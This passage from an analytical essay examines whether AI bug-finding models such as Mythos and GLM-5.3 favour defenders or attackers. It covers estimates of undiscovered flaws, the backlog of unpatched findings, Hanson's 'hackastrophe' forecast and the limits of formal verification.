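The formula is easiest to justify if every model has the same chance *p* of finding any given issue. Of *N* issues, the expected number missed by all three models is then *N*(1 − *p*)³, the number found by exactly one is 3*Np*(1 − *p*)², and the number found by exactly two is 3*Np*²(1 − *p*). Squaring the second expression and dividing by three times the third gives exactly the first. Echo's figures imply that *p* is about one in six. At that rate, the expected number of issues found by all three models is 1.3, and the actual number was one.

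Some issues are much harder to find than others, and all the searches tend to miss the hardest ones. The true total would then be higher than 288, which is why statisticians treat Chao2 as a minimum. But it is a safe minimum only if the searches are independent. If the models share blind spots because they learned from similar code, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when each model tends to find its own kind of flaw, because their findings then overlap too little. Echo interprets its results in this second way, so the true total may be below 288.

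Different runs of one model can also produce different findings. If two runs of Mythos would have overlapped as little as Mythos and GLM-5.3 did, then chance explains Echo's result, and the choice of model matters much less than Echo suggests. A defender would then do better to repeat the search with the same model than to buy access to more models.

False findings could distort the estimate more. Two models that make mistakes will seldom make the same one, and Bagnall's impression is that Samba's invalid reports are "all invalid in their own ways". False findings therefore mostly add to the number of issues found once, which the formula squares:

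| False findings among the 100 single ones | Real issues found | Estimated total | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | 288 | 58% |
| 30 | 91 | 173 | 47% |
| 50 | 71 | 113 | 37% |

Unnoticed duplicates have a similar effect. If ten pairs of single findings were the same ten issues in different words, the total would fall to about 182 and the share missed to 39%. Echo had screened its findings, so the top row may be close to the truth, but the phrase "potential issues" suggests some caution. The models rated 55 of the 121 as high or critical, and automated tests confirmed 31 at high severity. The other 24 may be real but less serious.

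Different models can find mostly different flaws even though Linux receives duplicate reports every day. Suppose each researcher who searches a program has a one in six chance of finding a certain flaw. Two researchers will both find it only about 3% of the time. But if thirty search, five will find it on average, and there is a 97% chance that at least two will. Popular software gets this many searches, while a little-known library may get one or none. The first premise is therefore much closer to the truth for Linux than for most of the software that people depend on.

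### From finding to fixing

Defenders got Mythos first, because Anthropic restricted it to about 50 partners and some open-source developers. The partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Their head start over users of GPT-5.5 lasted only weeks, and by August the Chinese company Zhipu had GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Zhipu reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). This would be strong evidence against the hardening argument if defenders had already searched those projects with Mythos. Otherwise, it mainly shows how much software defenders had yet to reach.

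The third premise has the worst record. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what has happened since to the flaws that Mythos and its other models find in open-source software:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
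| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The number reported includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent without outside review. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, the same share as in the worst case of the opening example. The patched flaws made up less than 2% of all candidates. More than 4,000 confirmed findings had not gone to maintainers, though some were duplicates of known bugs or problems that nobody would bother to fix.

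Fixing flaws, rather than finding them, is now what holds defenders back. In its May report on Glasswing, Anthropic says that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. In a July survey by Echo of more than 80 senior American security leaders, 37% named finding more flaws than they could fix as their biggest obstacle, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

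Critics doubt some of Anthropic's figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so little had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's published records against each other after nearly five months. The summary gave 421 patches, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. If many of the unpatched findings are trivial, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks.

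Garrity also noticed 18 flaws that other people had found and patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had been slow to report them, but the patches are still what we would expect if the hardening argument is right.

Companies that repair their own code do much better than open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers and have to deal with strangers' reports of problems they didn't know they had. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Mozilla fixed most of its Mythos findings in a single Firefox release.

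A patch protects only those who install it, and it reveals where the flaw was. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned one known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000. So a hospital that tests patches for a month before installing them may be in more danger during that month than before anybody found the flaw.

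*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* expects AI to favour defenders in new software, which developers can check before they release it. But many internet-connected devices, including some in power grids and chemical plants, run old software that no security team looks after, and some of it can't be updated. If defenders can find flaws in these devices but not fix them, attackers will concentrate there. A stronger system would then find old flaws that were never fixed, as well as new ones.

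### Hanson's "hackastrophe"

Robin Hanson expects gradual progress in AI, but he has forecast a "hackastrophe", a wave of AI-assisted hacking that could make ordinary software too dangerous to rely on. He argues that developers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but have usually been in too much of a hurry to sell their products. Most systems have therefore accumulated flaws, which AI makes easy to find. His forecast requires only that attackers find and exploit these flaws faster than defenders find and fix them, which could happen without a fast takeoff.

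Readers of the forecast disagreed about nearly every part of it. One said his firm was planning for months when every internet-connected computer might be down. Another thought Hanson gave careful developers too much credit, since Mythos had also found flaws in systems such as OpenBSD, whose makers had put security first. If even the best human practice leaves such flaws, haste can't be the only cause of them.

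A more optimistic reader answered that defenders don't have to fix every bug, because an attacker needs a way through each layer of a well-designed system. Someone else objected that patching might leave 80 exploitable parts where there had been 100, which would hardly slow an attacker. The two points are compatible, and partial patching can help a lot when a system has several layers. If an attacker must get through three independent layers and has a 90% chance of finding a usable flaw in each, he succeeds 73% of the time. If patching cuts the chance to 60% per layer, he succeeds only 22% of the time. Layers help less if one flaw lets him bypass all three.

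Early figures don't show a hacking catastrophe. Garrity counted 1,061 flaws found with AI and disclosed in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws disclosed in that period. The count leaves out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, which are the most worrying kind.

In late November the NCSC reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

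That is strong evidence about the attackers of autumn 2026, who mostly didn't need unknown flaws because so many organisations had left known ones open or had weak passwords and settings. It is weaker evidence about a more capable system, which might use zero-days and avoid notice. But some ordinary precautions work even when nobody knows which flaw an attacker will use. Anthropic's advice to defenders in May included requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default settings and keeping full records of activity. With such precautions in place, an intruder with a perfect exploit for one program may still be unable to reach anything useful.

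### Flaws that a proof rules out

Formal verification lets defenders protect a program without having to search better than the attacker. Someone states precisely what the program must never do and proves mathematically that it can't do it, and a separate program checks every step of the proof. If the proof rules out a certain kind of memory error, the program has no such error for a more intelligent system to find.

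In the forum debate about GPTx, one participant argued that a defender can eventually become unhackable, while a hacker will never be able to hack everything. Another agreed about the distant future but doubted that this would determine who gains in the meantime.

Until recently, verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof. This matters for the hardening argument because a general model can now both remove the flaws it notices and produce code in which whole classes of flaw are impossible, however capable the next model is.

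But a proof covers only what it states. For one of the 123, a library for RISC-V processors, the proofs show that certain test programs, which do one thing at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, or programs in which tasks running at the same time interfere with one another. A proof about memory also doesn't rule out the kind of mistake behind most of curl's recent vulnerabilities, such as sending a cookie to the wrong website.

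Someone also has to choose the right property to prove. Spring notes that software can match its specification and still do the wrong thing, especially when people use it in a situation its designers didn't consider. And a proof about a design doesn't automatically apply to the code. Böhme mentions a hacker who stole $31 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in July 2017. Researchers had formally verified that the underlying protocol was sound, but the flaw was in a program that implemented it.

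Programming languages designed to prevent memory errors have a similar gap. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in such a language. Cloud companies use this kind of software to keep customers' systems apart. Software that controls hardware has to handle raw memory directly in a few places, where the language's protection doesn't apply, and the flaw was in one of those places. Mythos couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit, although an attacker could easily have used it to crash the host machine.

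Verified code is also rare for now. Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 open-source projects, more than five times the number of libraries in the October announcement, and a typical application combines many libraries with code of its own. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, because defenders can remove flaws before releasing new code. They also warn that the transition may be tumultuous. Proofs will make new software safer before they help older devices, such as a ten-year-old security camera that still runs its original code.
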